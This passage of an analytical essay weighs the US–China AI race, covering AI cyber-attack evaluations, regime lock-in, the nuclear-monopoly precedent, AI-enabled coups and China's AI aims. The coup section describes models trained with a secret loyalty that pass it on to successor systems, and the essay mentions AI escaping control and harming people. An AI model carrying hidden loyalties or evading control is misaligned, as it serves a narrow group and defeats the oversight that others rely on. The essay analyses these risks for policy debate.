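Some delays in adopting AI are deliberate and could vanish in an emergency. Narayanan and Kapoor observed in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI's spread into some fields lags decades behind its invention, largely for safety reasons. A government that expected to lose a war would drop many of the safeguards behind these delays, and Ukraine's rapid adoption of drones shows how quickly an army can change when it must. Peacetime delays therefore probably overstate the obstacles in a contest between superpowers.

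Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their early tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers AI agents produced. Parts of weapons research, such as the shape of a wing, have checkable answers, but nobody can check whether a plan for a disarming strike would work until somebody tries it. AI progress on checkable tasks may therefore be weak evidence for the last step of Aschenbrenner's argument.

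### The evidence from cyberattacks

Hacking requires few of these steps. A model that can break into computers is already close to being a weapon, and running another copy takes only computing power. If a lead of a few months can bring a military advantage, that advantage should appear first in hacking.

The clearest evidence so far is *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute on 1 December 2026. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and it is the hardest the institute has built. Two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five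 hours*, 2026). The models went beyond known techniques by forming hypotheses and building their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier simulations.

In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, though it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In hacking, a lead of a few months can be the difference between always failing a test and always passing it.

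The institute was careful about what its result covered. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains, the conditions differed from a real attack in several ways:

- OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off.
- The network had automated defences, but no security team watched it or responded.
- A setup mistake gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold.
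- The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users. The models had no internet access.

The network's small size could have made the task easier or harder, since a small network has less to search but also fewer weak points. The lack of defenders matters most for war, because the test did not measure whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do damage on a live network. The institute nevertheless described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do.

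Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation of the older model, concluded that it could pose a meaningful risk to real systems because it consistently found and exploited serious weaknesses. The model did not succeed against fully hardened targets, and its evasion score of 52% was almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's. A military command network would be more like a fully hardened target than like Zero Energy, and people would be defending it.

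The institute considers its result consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating, the highest in the company's safety framework. OpenAI gives a model that rating if, for example, it can develop working attacks on many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention, using flaws unknown to the defenders. Such a capability has military uses. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), in which Peter Haigh wrote that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

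Attacks outside the laboratory have been less dramatic. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since a June warning from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, but that attacks had not risen comparably. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, although the attackers exploited no new weaknesses.

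The NCSC partly blamed cheap, capable open models for the rise, so the ability to attack is already spreading well beyond the leading labs. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail by six to seven months on cybersecurity, which suggests how long a leader's advantage over everyone else might last. In that time, a country could steal secrets, plant hidden access for later use or, in a war, temporarily disable an enemy's communications. Fearon accepts that an army would fight far better in the short run if it could find every enemy intrusion while blinding the enemy's systems, though he doesn't know whether this is realistic. If both sides had similar AI, he thinks war might even become slightly less likely, because neither could be sure that its own systems would work.

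The same models can search a country's own networks for weaknesses and help fix them. A country with a six-month lead could do this before its rivals caught up, which would make it safer without giving it power over anyone. For now, attackers seem to gain more. Dave Chismon of the NCSC said in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and that he expected automated defences to struggle to keep pace.

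## How much worse a rival's win would be, and how long it would last

How much military dominance harmed the losers would depend on how the winner used it and how long it lasted. People who hold the winner-take-all belief think it would last indefinitely (claim 3) and that the rival would use it far more harmfully than their own side would (claim 4).

The size of e, the enmity a racer feels, depends on how good its own victory would be as well as how bad the rival's would be. Americans who fear a Chinese victory often take the alternative for granted. Let 1 be a victory that leaves a free country free, and 0 an AI disaster. If one's own victory is worth v on this scale and the rival's is worth u, then

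e = 1 − u/v.

The calculations so far assumed that v, the value of one's own victory, is 1. If the rival's victory is worth 0.5, lowering v from 1 to 0.8 reduces e from 0.5 to 0.375.

### How AI could make a regime permanent

Lock-in is an arrangement of power or values so stable that it lasts for generations or indefinitely. The Soviet Union lasted 69 years, and the Chinese Communist Party has governed for 77. Anyone who believes claim 3 therefore needs a reason to think AI would remove the threats that brought down earlier regimes.

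One threat to a regime's hold on power is that soldiers disobey. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. The obedient robot soldiers and police that Aschenbrenner describes in *Situational Awareness* would remove this threat.

Citizens can also revolt, but they need to organise in secret first. Aschenbrenner imagines AI systems that check every citizen for dissent, helped by almost perfect lie detection. Strikes would also give citizens less leverage. Poland's communist government had to negotiate with the Solidarity movement in 1980 because it could not run the shipyards without the strikers, whereas a government whose machines did the work could ignore a strike.

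Rulers also die, and their successors often change course. Within a month of Mao Zedong's death in September 1976, the new leadership had arrested his closest allies, and within a few years Deng Xiaoping had reversed much of his economic policy. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) explain in *AGI and Lock-in* how AI could prevent such reversals. A ruler could train AI systems on detailed information about his values and store many identical copies. If one copy became corrupted, the others could be used to find and fix the error. If a question came up that the ruler had never considered, a fresh copy could work out what he would have wanted. Human institutions drift because each generation reinterprets the founders' wishes, but a digital copy doesn't have to change. *AGI and Lock-in* concludes that an institution built this way could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly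 trillions.

Finnveden and colleagues claim that AGI would make it possible for an institution to achieve lasting stability, but they don't forecast that anyone will do it. Such stability would depend on two demanding conditions. The institution's AI would have to reliably do what the institution wanted, which remains an unsolved problem. The institution would also need protection from outsiders, such as the foreign armies that destroyed Nazi Germany. Finnveden and colleagues expect lasting stability if most of the world's economic and military power stands behind the institution.

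How long a regime lasts depends on how many threats it faces. Suppose there are four, each with a 1% chance of ending the regime in any year. It then has an even chance of lasting 17 years. If AI removed three of the four threats, it would have an even chance of lasting 69 years. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, the combined risk would have to be below 0.07% a year. So AI could make dictatorships much longer-lived without making them permanent. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a stable world dictatorship could still deprive humanity of most of the value of its future, even if a successful revolution remained possible but very unlikely.

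The early years might be the riskiest for the dictator. He would be replacing officers he knew with machines that somebody else had programmed, and an engineer who gave the machines a hidden loyalty could overthrow him without recruiting any soldiers.

### Rule at home and rule over others

Most of these mechanisms protect a ruler from his own subjects, so they are little evidence that he could rule other countries. A government doesn't have to win the race to lock in its rule at home. If China obtained robot police a year after the United States, the Communist Party could use them just as well against dissidents. Permanent dictatorship in China would be a terrible outcome for 1.4 billion people, but it could follow an American victory as easily as a Chinese one. It should therefore count towards an American's e only if an American victory would prevent it. To be sure of preventing it, the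 United States would probably have to overthrow a nuclear-armed government or force it to give up its AI.

To rule others permanently, the winner would have to stop every other country from building its own superintelligence. Today that would mean monitoring large data centres and the supply of advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. The winner's surveillance would improve too, but it would have to watch more and more places, and a single failure could create a new rival.

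The winner could also fall behind in industry. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an "industrial explosion", in which robots build factories that build more robots. In their example, a robot costs $100,000, runs around the clock, and does $250,000 worth of work a year for $25,000 in running costs. It pays for itself in under six months, so an owner who reinvested everything could double the number of robots in that time. They warn that authoritarian countries might grow faster, because they can force a higher rate of saving and may ignore environmental rules. If the winner of the AI race had twice its rival's industry and doubled it every six months, while the rival doubled its own every five months, the rival would catch up in two and a half years.

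An American victory might fade unless the United States used its lead to hold China back, and a Chinese victory might fade unless China did the same to the United States. To stay dominant, either winner would have to intrude on other countries rather than let them develop freely, however good its intentions.

Lock-in at home could prolong an existing empire. Soviet control of eastern Europe ended in 1989 largely because Mikhail Gorbachev refused to send in troops. His predecessors had sent them into Hungary and Czechoslovakia, and a system that preserved an earlier leader's wishes would have done the same in 1989. But the regime would first have to acquire the empire, so the argument still depends on claim 2.

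### The American nuclear monopoly

The nearest precedent is the period when only the United States had nuclear weapons, from the Trinity test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Writers on AI often draw on it. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* argues that the United States could in theory have used those four years to become an unchallengeable world government. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* asks how appropriate such comparisons are.

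Americans discussed using the atomic monopoly to wage preventive war, attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. The historian Gian Gentile writes that this idea became widespread and influenced postwar planning, although leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first went against a powerful American ideal. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy.

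The other was a bargain over international control, for which *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists seven proposals between July 1944 and June 1946. The official American offer, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946, would have put dangerous atomic work everywhere under an international authority. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, President Truman refused to give up American bombs without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build its own. Baruch added compulsory inspections and the threat of sanctions, which he insisted no country should be able to veto. The Soviet Union wanted the existing bombs destroyed first. Its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said the plan's real purpose was to secure "a veiled monopoly" for the United States (American Scientist).

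This failure bears on Aschenbrenner's hope that the United States can win first and then offer others a deal. He cites nuclear weapons as proof that the approach works, since America offered help with peaceful nuclear energy in return for a non-proliferation regime. But the treaty behind that regime dates from 1968, when the Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons, and the Soviets helped draft it. When the United States still had a nuclear monopoly, the Soviet Union rejected its offer because it did not trust the Americans.

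The United States did not dominate the world by force partly because it had very few bombs. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* describes a plan to drop 196 atomic bombs on 20 Soviet urban centres. The planners lacked reliable information about the stockpile and did not know it held only nine. They also expected to lose up to 35% of the attacking bombers. At that loss rate, about six of the nine bombs would have reached their targets, assuming each bomber carried one bomb and the losses came before the target.

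By 1949 the stockpile was much larger, and the military asked what using it would achieve. A committee under the Air Force general Hubert Harmon studied a planned attack with 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or critically weaken its leaders' hold on the population. Meanwhile the Soviet army could have advanced into western Europe, where the United States had few troops left.

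The American nuclear monopoly made Soviet leaders cautious. They blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin in June 1948, but didn't shoot down the aircraft that kept the city supplied for almost a year. The monopoly didn't stop them from helping the Czechoslovak communists consolidate power in February 1948 or from building their own bomb. It gave the United States some influence over what its rival did, but far less than control.

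Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* recounts how hard American officials tried to predict when the US nuclear monopoly would end, and how the Soviet test surprised even those whose forecasts had been about right. In 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who led America's wartime research, thought a capable country might catch up in three or four years. Yet in July 1949, weeks before the test, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most probable date. Spies in the Manhattan Project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had given the Soviet Union the plutonium bomb design it copied.

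A monopoly on superintelligence might be easier to exploit than the American monopoly on atomic bombs was. The first atomic bombs did not help anyone build more bombs, but superintelligence could design weapons, run the factories and find a rival's hidden laboratories. The United States also held back from attacking the Soviet Union partly because its leaders thought a preventive war would be wrong, and other leaders might not share that view.

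In other respects the United States was in a better position in 1945 than the winner of an AI race would be. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons, while China has hundreds. America's nuclear lead lasted four years, while recent estimates put its AI companies' lead at three to nine months. After spies handed over the bomb's design, Soviet engineers still needed years to build reactors and make plutonium, but a country that stole a superintelligence would need only enough chips to run it. The precedent doesn't rule out lasting dominance through AI, but it counts against the idea that being first automatically leads to dominance.

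### What the Chinese government's record supports

The case for claim 4 rests mainly on how the Chinese Communist Party has treated the people it governs. Aschenbrenner cites the detention of Uyghurs, the suppression of Hong Kong, and the deaths under Mao from famine, persecution and execution, which he puts at 40 to 80 million. He describes a state that tracks phones, collects DNA, recruits citizens to report on their neighbours, and takes families to police stations when a child abroad attends a protest. Xi Jinping has removed his own term limit, and the party threatens to take Taiwan by force.

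This record is strong evidence of what life under the party's rule would be like, since a government that does these things to its own citizens would be unlikely to treat a conquered people better. The record is much weaker evidence that the party would try to rule other countries, because a dictatorship that is brutal at home can still be cautious abroad. China last fought a full-scale war in 1979, when it invaded Vietnam and withdrew within a month. The political scientist Taylor Fravel found in 2005 that China had offered compromises in 17 of its 23 territorial disputes since 1949, often accepting less than half of the disputed land.

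Fravel's explanation for the compromises is less reassuring than their number. He found that Chinese leaders usually compromised when they faced unrest at home, such as revolts in Tibet and Xinjiang, and needed their neighbours' help. If AI ended unrest at home, it would also remove that reason to compromise. China has behaved more aggressively as it has grown stronger. It has built military bases on artificial islands in the South China Sea, and in 2016 it rejected an international tribunal's ruling against its claims there. In a treaty with Britain it promised Hong Kong a high degree of autonomy until 2047, but in 2020 it imposed a national security law that crushed the opposition. Other countries would have reason to doubt a dominant China's promise to leave them alone.

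The historical record can't settle how bad a rival's win would be, because China has never had the power that the belief assumes. A dominant China might rule other countries directly, or it might let them govern themselves as long as they accepted its position on Taiwan, silenced its critics and built no advanced AI. Suppose direct rule is a loss of 0.9 and looser domination a loss of 0.4. Someone who thinks the two equally likely should put the loss at 0.65. In the earlier worked example, where racing raises the chance of winning from 50% to 70%, a person certain that a rival's win would be permanent would then tolerate a 22% risk instead of 29%.

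Claim 4 also compares two powers, and America's record abroad is mixed. During the decades when no other country could match its power, the United States did not annex its neighbours, but it invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that turned out not to exist. In January 2025 President Trump declined to rule out using force to gain control of Greenland, a Danish territory. A Dane could reasonably see a smaller difference between the two victories than an American does, while still preferring the American one.

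### How a democracy's own victory could go wrong

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the belief's second claim to argue against its fourth. If superintelligence could defeat any foreign army, whoever controlled it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the national security establishment, could also defeat everyone else in their own country. The United States could therefore lose its democracy even if it beat China.

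*AI-enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how AI could help one person or a small group seize power. Until now, anyone who wanted to do so needed the help of many people, any of whom could refuse. A head of state could do without them by replacing officers and civil servants with AI systems that answered to him personally. Someone inside an AI company could also train a model to have a secret loyalty. If that model helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and the army might buy the resulting systems without knowing about it. Or a few people might keep the strongest model to themselves during an intelligence explosion and set thousands of copies to work on strategy, hacking and weapons. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also warns that rapid progress could severely erode checks on power within states and companies,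 and between branches of government.

An American can reply that China is already a dictatorship, with one party controlling the army, the courts and the press. On this view, permanent dictatorship is also a risk in the United States, but anyone trying to seize power there would have to overcome elections, independent courts, fifty state governments and several competing AI companies.

Laws help, but they have often depended on people who hesitated to obey orders. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Lawmakers got inside and voted to end martial law less than three hours later. They succeeded partly because citizens blocked the soldiers and some commanders did not carry out orders to drag the lawmakers out. A robot force that obeyed every order could have closed the building before the vote.

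Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with a coup and let outsiders check it for hidden loyalties. They also want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers, so that no one person's systems can overpower all the others. Katzke and Futerman agree that AI would have to refuse unlawful orders, as good soldiers do, but they doubt that a country in a race would get this right, because its project would work fast and in secret, without public debate. They also suggest that no arrangement could make superintelligence compatible with democracy, in which case the best available outcome would be "enlightened despotism".

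That last step is less convincing because it depends on one small group controlling a system far stronger than anything else in the country. If several companies and public bodies had comparable systems, none could easily overpower the others. But sharing the technology among more organisations would give Chinese spies more places to steal it from. A single secret project would offer the best protection against theft, but it would also be the easiest for a small group to capture. A country that feared only its rival would therefore probably choose the arrangement most dangerous to its own democracy.

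### The danger both sides share

The rival's victory could also be bad because its AI escaped control. Rendall and colleagues stress that such an AI could harm people without being hostile to anyone, for example by using up resources they need while pursuing some other goal. This would be just as bad for Americans whether the AI came from California or Beijing. So loss of control gives America a reason to prefer its own victory only if Chinese developers would be more careless than American ones.

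Suppose that e is 0.5 when both sides' systems are safe. If each project then has a 20% chance of disaster, the value of an American victory falls from 1 to 0.8 and that of a Chinese one from 0.5 to 0.4. The ratio is the same, so e is still 0.5. If only the Chinese project's risk changes, e rises to 0.56 at a risk of 30% and falls to 0.44 at 10%.

It is hard to judge which side is more careless. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, gave the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu AI failing grades for safety, and its best grade for an American company was Anthropic's C+. But the grades depended heavily on what companies published, and Chinese companies publish less about safety. Rendall and colleagues observe that the Trump administration has sought global AI dominance while showing little concern for whether superintelligence would be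 aligned with human aims. American labs also have the most capable systems and have already had serious accidents with them. This evidence supports at most a modest addition to e.

### Enmity recalculated

In the earlier formula, e = 0.9P + 0.1(1 − P), P is the probability that a win would be decisive and permanent. To include the danger at home, let L stand for the loss from living permanently under the rival (0.9 in that formula) and k for the chance that a small group seizes permanent power after one's own decisive win. Suppose that a seizure would be as bad as the rival's rule. Then

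v = 1 − PkL

and

u = 1 − [LP + 0.1(1 − P)].

The next table gives e = 1 − u/v for several values, with the tolerated risk in the worked example in brackets. Someone who gives each of the first three claims a 70% chance has a P of 0.34.

| Beliefs about the rival's win | No risk of a seizure at home | 1 in 5 | 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly permanent, loss of 0.9 | 0.90 (29%) | 0.88 (29%) | 0.82 (27%) |
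| Certainly permanent, loss of 0.65 | 0.65 (22%) | 0.60 (21%) | 0.48 (17%) |
| P of 0.34, loss of 0.9 | 0.37 (14%) | 0.33 (13%) | 0.26 (11%) |
| P of 0.34, loss of 0.65 | 0.29 (12%) | 0.26 (11%) | 0.20 (9%) |

The risk of losing freedom at home changes the top row surprisingly little. Someone who thinks permanent Chinese rule would be almost as bad as extinction should still want to avoid it, even if their own side had only a 50% chance of staying free.

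The table assumes, however, that a seizure is equally likely whether America races or holds back. Katzke and Futerman's point about speed and secrecy implies that racing would make it more likely. Take a person in the top row who thinks that the chance of a seizure after a win is 20% if America is careful and 40% if it races. A careful win is then worth 0.82 and a win by racing 0.64. Holding back is worth

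0.5 × 0.95 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.1 ≈ 0.44,

and racing with a disaster risk of r is worth

0.7 × (1 − r) × 0.64 + 0.3 × 0.1.

The two are equal when r is about 9%, so the tolerated risk falls from 29% to about 9%, although this person still believes a Chinese win would be permanent and terrible. With chances of 10% and 20% instead, the tolerated risk would be about 21%.

The danger at home also matters more if holding back might mean that nobody builds superintelligence. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States thinks that building it carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that China will build it with 20% probability if the United States doesn't. If Chinese dominance is as bad as losing control, the United States does better to go ahead, because it faces a 10% chance of the worst outcome instead of 20%. But if a world without superintelligence is as good as a safe American victory,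 and both are worth 1 while losing control is worth 0, then going ahead is worth 0.9 and holding back is worth 1 − 0.2e, where e is how bad a Chinese victory is relative to losing control. The United States should then hold back if e is below 0.5. If there is also a 20% chance that someone seizes power at home, and a seizure would destroy 90% of the value of winning, going ahead is worth only 0.9 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.9), or about 0.74. Holding back is worth at least 0.8, even if a Chinese victory is as bad as losing control.

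The loss of 0.9 is a value judgement, and people have disagreed about it. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who worked on the atomic bomb when some scientists feared the first test might ignite the atmosphere. Compton said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Someone who shares that view has a low e, even if they are certain the rival's rule would last for centuries.

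## Whether the rival is running the same race

The fifth claim in the winner-take-all belief is that the rival is in the race and could win. American officials usually take this for granted. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that China is second and "trailing substantially". The Brookings podcast *The Beijing Brief* played clips of both statements in June 2026. Its host, Ryan Hass, said that the Trump administration often uses the race to explain why it wants more energy production and less regulation of AI companies.

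Neither official said what China was racing towards. If China isn't trying to build superintelligence, holding back does little to reduce the United States' chance of finishing first. But Chinese companies might still build it while their government is thinking mainly about factories.

### What the Chinese government wants from AI

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, set a goal for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. *An anon asks the question*, published in April 2025 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, presents the dispute over such goals as a debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing the United States to AGI, and a Skeptic, who doubts it. The Skeptic points out that the government first concentrated on facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and industrial automation. It spent only about $300 million on its "AI megaproject",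 which paid for dozens of small research projects.

The Chinese government's main AI programme is now the AI+ Initiative, which aims to put AI to work across the economy. Its text does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, and its most urgent aims are to boost growth and cope with an ageing population. China's top planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which all changed the world without producing a single winner.

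Part of the dispute is about translation. In spring 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI in the American sense or AI that handles many tasks. A few months later an article in the party newspaper, People's Daily, explained it in the second sense. The industry ministry then made *tongyong rengong zhineng* a funding priority, alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. The projects it described included data centres with 1,024 chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

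Beijing has also been willing to slow down its own companies. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for a licence to offer it to the public while regulators finished writing the rules.

In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his April testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution said that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. He thinks they are running several other races, and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* makes the same case. One race is to get more out of each chip. Another is to get people everywhere to use Chinese models, which companies offer as free downloads. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

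The third race is to build AI into machines. The Chinese company Unitree said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. *Embodied AI*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer (2025), says Beijing believes that real dominance in AI will come from systems that act in the physical world.

The Chinese government may well want to dominate AI, but through robots, exports and factories. That kind of lead builds up over years and leaves others time to respond. It is still a serious worry for the United States, because fielding weapons depends heavily on manufacturing, where China is stronger. Better factories and faster procurement would help the United States in this race, but taking risks with frontier training would do little to win it.

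### Money and chips

China's spending also doesn't look like an all-out effort to build AGI. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, and in April Chan put the planned 2026 spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced $140 billion of AI finance over five years, or $28 billion a year, but that also covers robots, drones, new materials and biomanufacturing.

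China's spending might be low only because it can't get the chips. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that Huawei's 2026 output of advanced AI chips will equal 62,000 to 160,000 of one Nvidia model, compared with an American figure of 6.89 million. China also has imported and smuggled chips, so its total computing power is larger than Huawei's output suggests. But leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have all named the shortage of advanced chips as their main constraint. ChinaTalk's Believer argues that they would build giant clusters if they could.

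The best single piece of evidence about China's intentions is the Skeptic's point about how it distributes its AI chips. China added an estimated one million or more in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but scattered them among small data centres, many of which stood partly idle. Export controls can explain why China has few chips, but not why it spreads them so thinly. A government that wanted AGI first would have an obvious reason to pool them, and according to Transformer, Beijing had made no concerted move to do so by spring 2026.

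### The founders who do want AGI

Some of China's best AI companies openly pursue AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, says, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, has called it "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has named it his company's ultimate goal. In January 2026 Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu held a summit in Beijing called AGI-Next, where Yang spoke alongside Zhipu's founder and leading researchers from Alibaba and Tencent. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) introduces a transcript.

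Wu's stated reason is commercial. He argues that wages make up half of global output, so AGI would create the world's largest industry. An American investor could make the same argument. It is a reason to hurry that does not involve defeating another country.

Others in the industry are less interested. Robin Li of Baidu has said that nobody knows how to reach AGI yet. ChinaTalk's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes a Chinese ranking of 26 AI leaders, some of them foreign, with one quotation for each. Many of the 26 believe in AGI, but only two of the quotations discuss it. Several prominent scientists also expect a different route from the American one. Zhu Songchun, who heads a Beijing institute devoted to general AI, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, think that true AGI will need a body. Scientists who believe this have little reason to rely only on ever larger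 language models.

ChinaTalk's writers judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case overall, most clearly about the government. They also thought the question was misleading because it treats a country as a single actor, when its founders are ambitious, its officials cautious and its investors wavering. They limited their verdict to early 2025.

### Whether China's aims changed in 2026

Some evidence since then favours the Believer. China's new five-year plan, published in March 2026, promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" and calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls, especially on chips. In July Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time.

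The same month, Huang Ping, an assistant dean at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (Shenzhen), described AI as a "knockout game" with the United States, in language very close to the American belief. As Laura Zhou (2026) reported in *Why AI race with US is a ‘knockout game’ China cannot afford to lose*, Huang warned that China could lose its technological sovereignty and national security, and that a decline in its power could shift its leverage over Taiwan.

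Huang was urging the government to change course, so the article is better evidence of fear among Chinese strategists than of official policy. He complained that state universities stifle creative research and wanted technology companies to lead it. He also wanted strong support for open-source AI to counter the market dominance of expensive American models. His willingness to give the technology away suggests he did not expect one breakthrough to settle the competition.

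Williams (2025) had argued earlier, in The Washington Quarterly, that China was already mobilising to outpace the United States in AI, with Xi's determination galvanising the party and drawing in cities and companies. That may be true, but the effort could be aimed at using AI rather than building AGI. Henrietta Levin of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, quoted in Gulf News' *What the US–China race for AI dominance means for energy security*, thinks both governments increasingly believe that AI could decide their overall competition. She still sees the United States racing towards AGI and China focusing much more on applying existing technology.

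Xi's speech supports her reading. He strongly endorsed open source and said AI must always remain under human control. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, the staff writer Irene Zhang noted that China's major AI documents had kept the same themes since about 2022, with somewhat more on safety recently. Her colleagues thought Beijing still sees AI as a normal technology and a promising export, like others it has sold for twenty years.

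In 2025 ChinaTalk named a radical concentration of resources and a new tone in public statements as the signs that would change its view. Neither appears in the speech or the plan. Moonshot launched its Kimi K3 model days before Xi spoke and planned to publish the weights too.

A shock could change this quickly. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk doesn't doubt that the Chinese government would change its policy if an AI frightened it. His staff described a scenario in which the state takes over a lab's breakthrough model for its own use and lets the company release only a weakened version. Three of them put the chance of this happening at 15%. Their main doubt was whether officials would recognise such a model in time.

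### Where the American story came from

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies frontier AI risk at Cambridge, goes further than ChinaTalk's Skeptic. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a 2026 book chapter quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he concludes that the story that China is racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

He set out much of the evidence with the researcher Kristy Loke in a 2025 article for The Wire China. They write that most of Beijing's influential advisers see today's methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. The leadership has not made AGI a national target, and it isn't clear that it considers AGI desirable. Since 2024 the government has moved to protect private companies and relax its control over them, whereas a state-run crash programme would require the opposite.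 It has also backed an AI safety association and called for international cooperation. The two conclude that the race to AGI is between American companies.

"When the chips are down", which Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors published in April 2026, examines how the story spread in Washington and whom it served. The paper traces the argument through advertisements, company submissions, testimony to Congress, lobbying campaigns and government appointments, from China's 2017 plan to the second Trump administration. The Transformer article, by one of the co-authors, presents much of the same material.

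The examples span almost a decade:

- In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "Manhattan Project" for AGI, and said that his company would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later decided that it was a sales pitch.
- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors.
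- In 2024 a website that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead.
- In its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and tied it to every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

The article also traces the idea through people with no product to sell. Officials in the Biden administration came to think that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to get it would have a lasting advantage. Several of them came from research centres funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. (The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.)

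The strongest finding is that the story of a race with China easily survived a reversal of policy. Under Biden, beating China meant denying it chips. David Sacks, then the Trump White House's AI czar, said that winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", which is an argument for selling China chips. Since the same story supports both policies, it does little to inform either.

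But a belief can be true even if people profit from it. The companies' interests also conflict, since Nvidia gains from selling chips to China and Anthropic gains from limits on its Chinese competitors. A history of who used the argument doesn't show how far it persuaded officials who already distrusted China for other reasons. The general idea isn't only American either. Putin said in 2017 that the leader in AI would rule the world. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim holds up better in its narrow form, which is specifically about China racing to superintelligence.

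### Hidden intentions and visible capabilities

Believers reply that an authoritarian government can hide its goals, and they have a good precedent. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its programme to tens of thousands of workers. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. China would presumably talk about factories and health care, as it does now, even if it wanted a surprise breakthrough.

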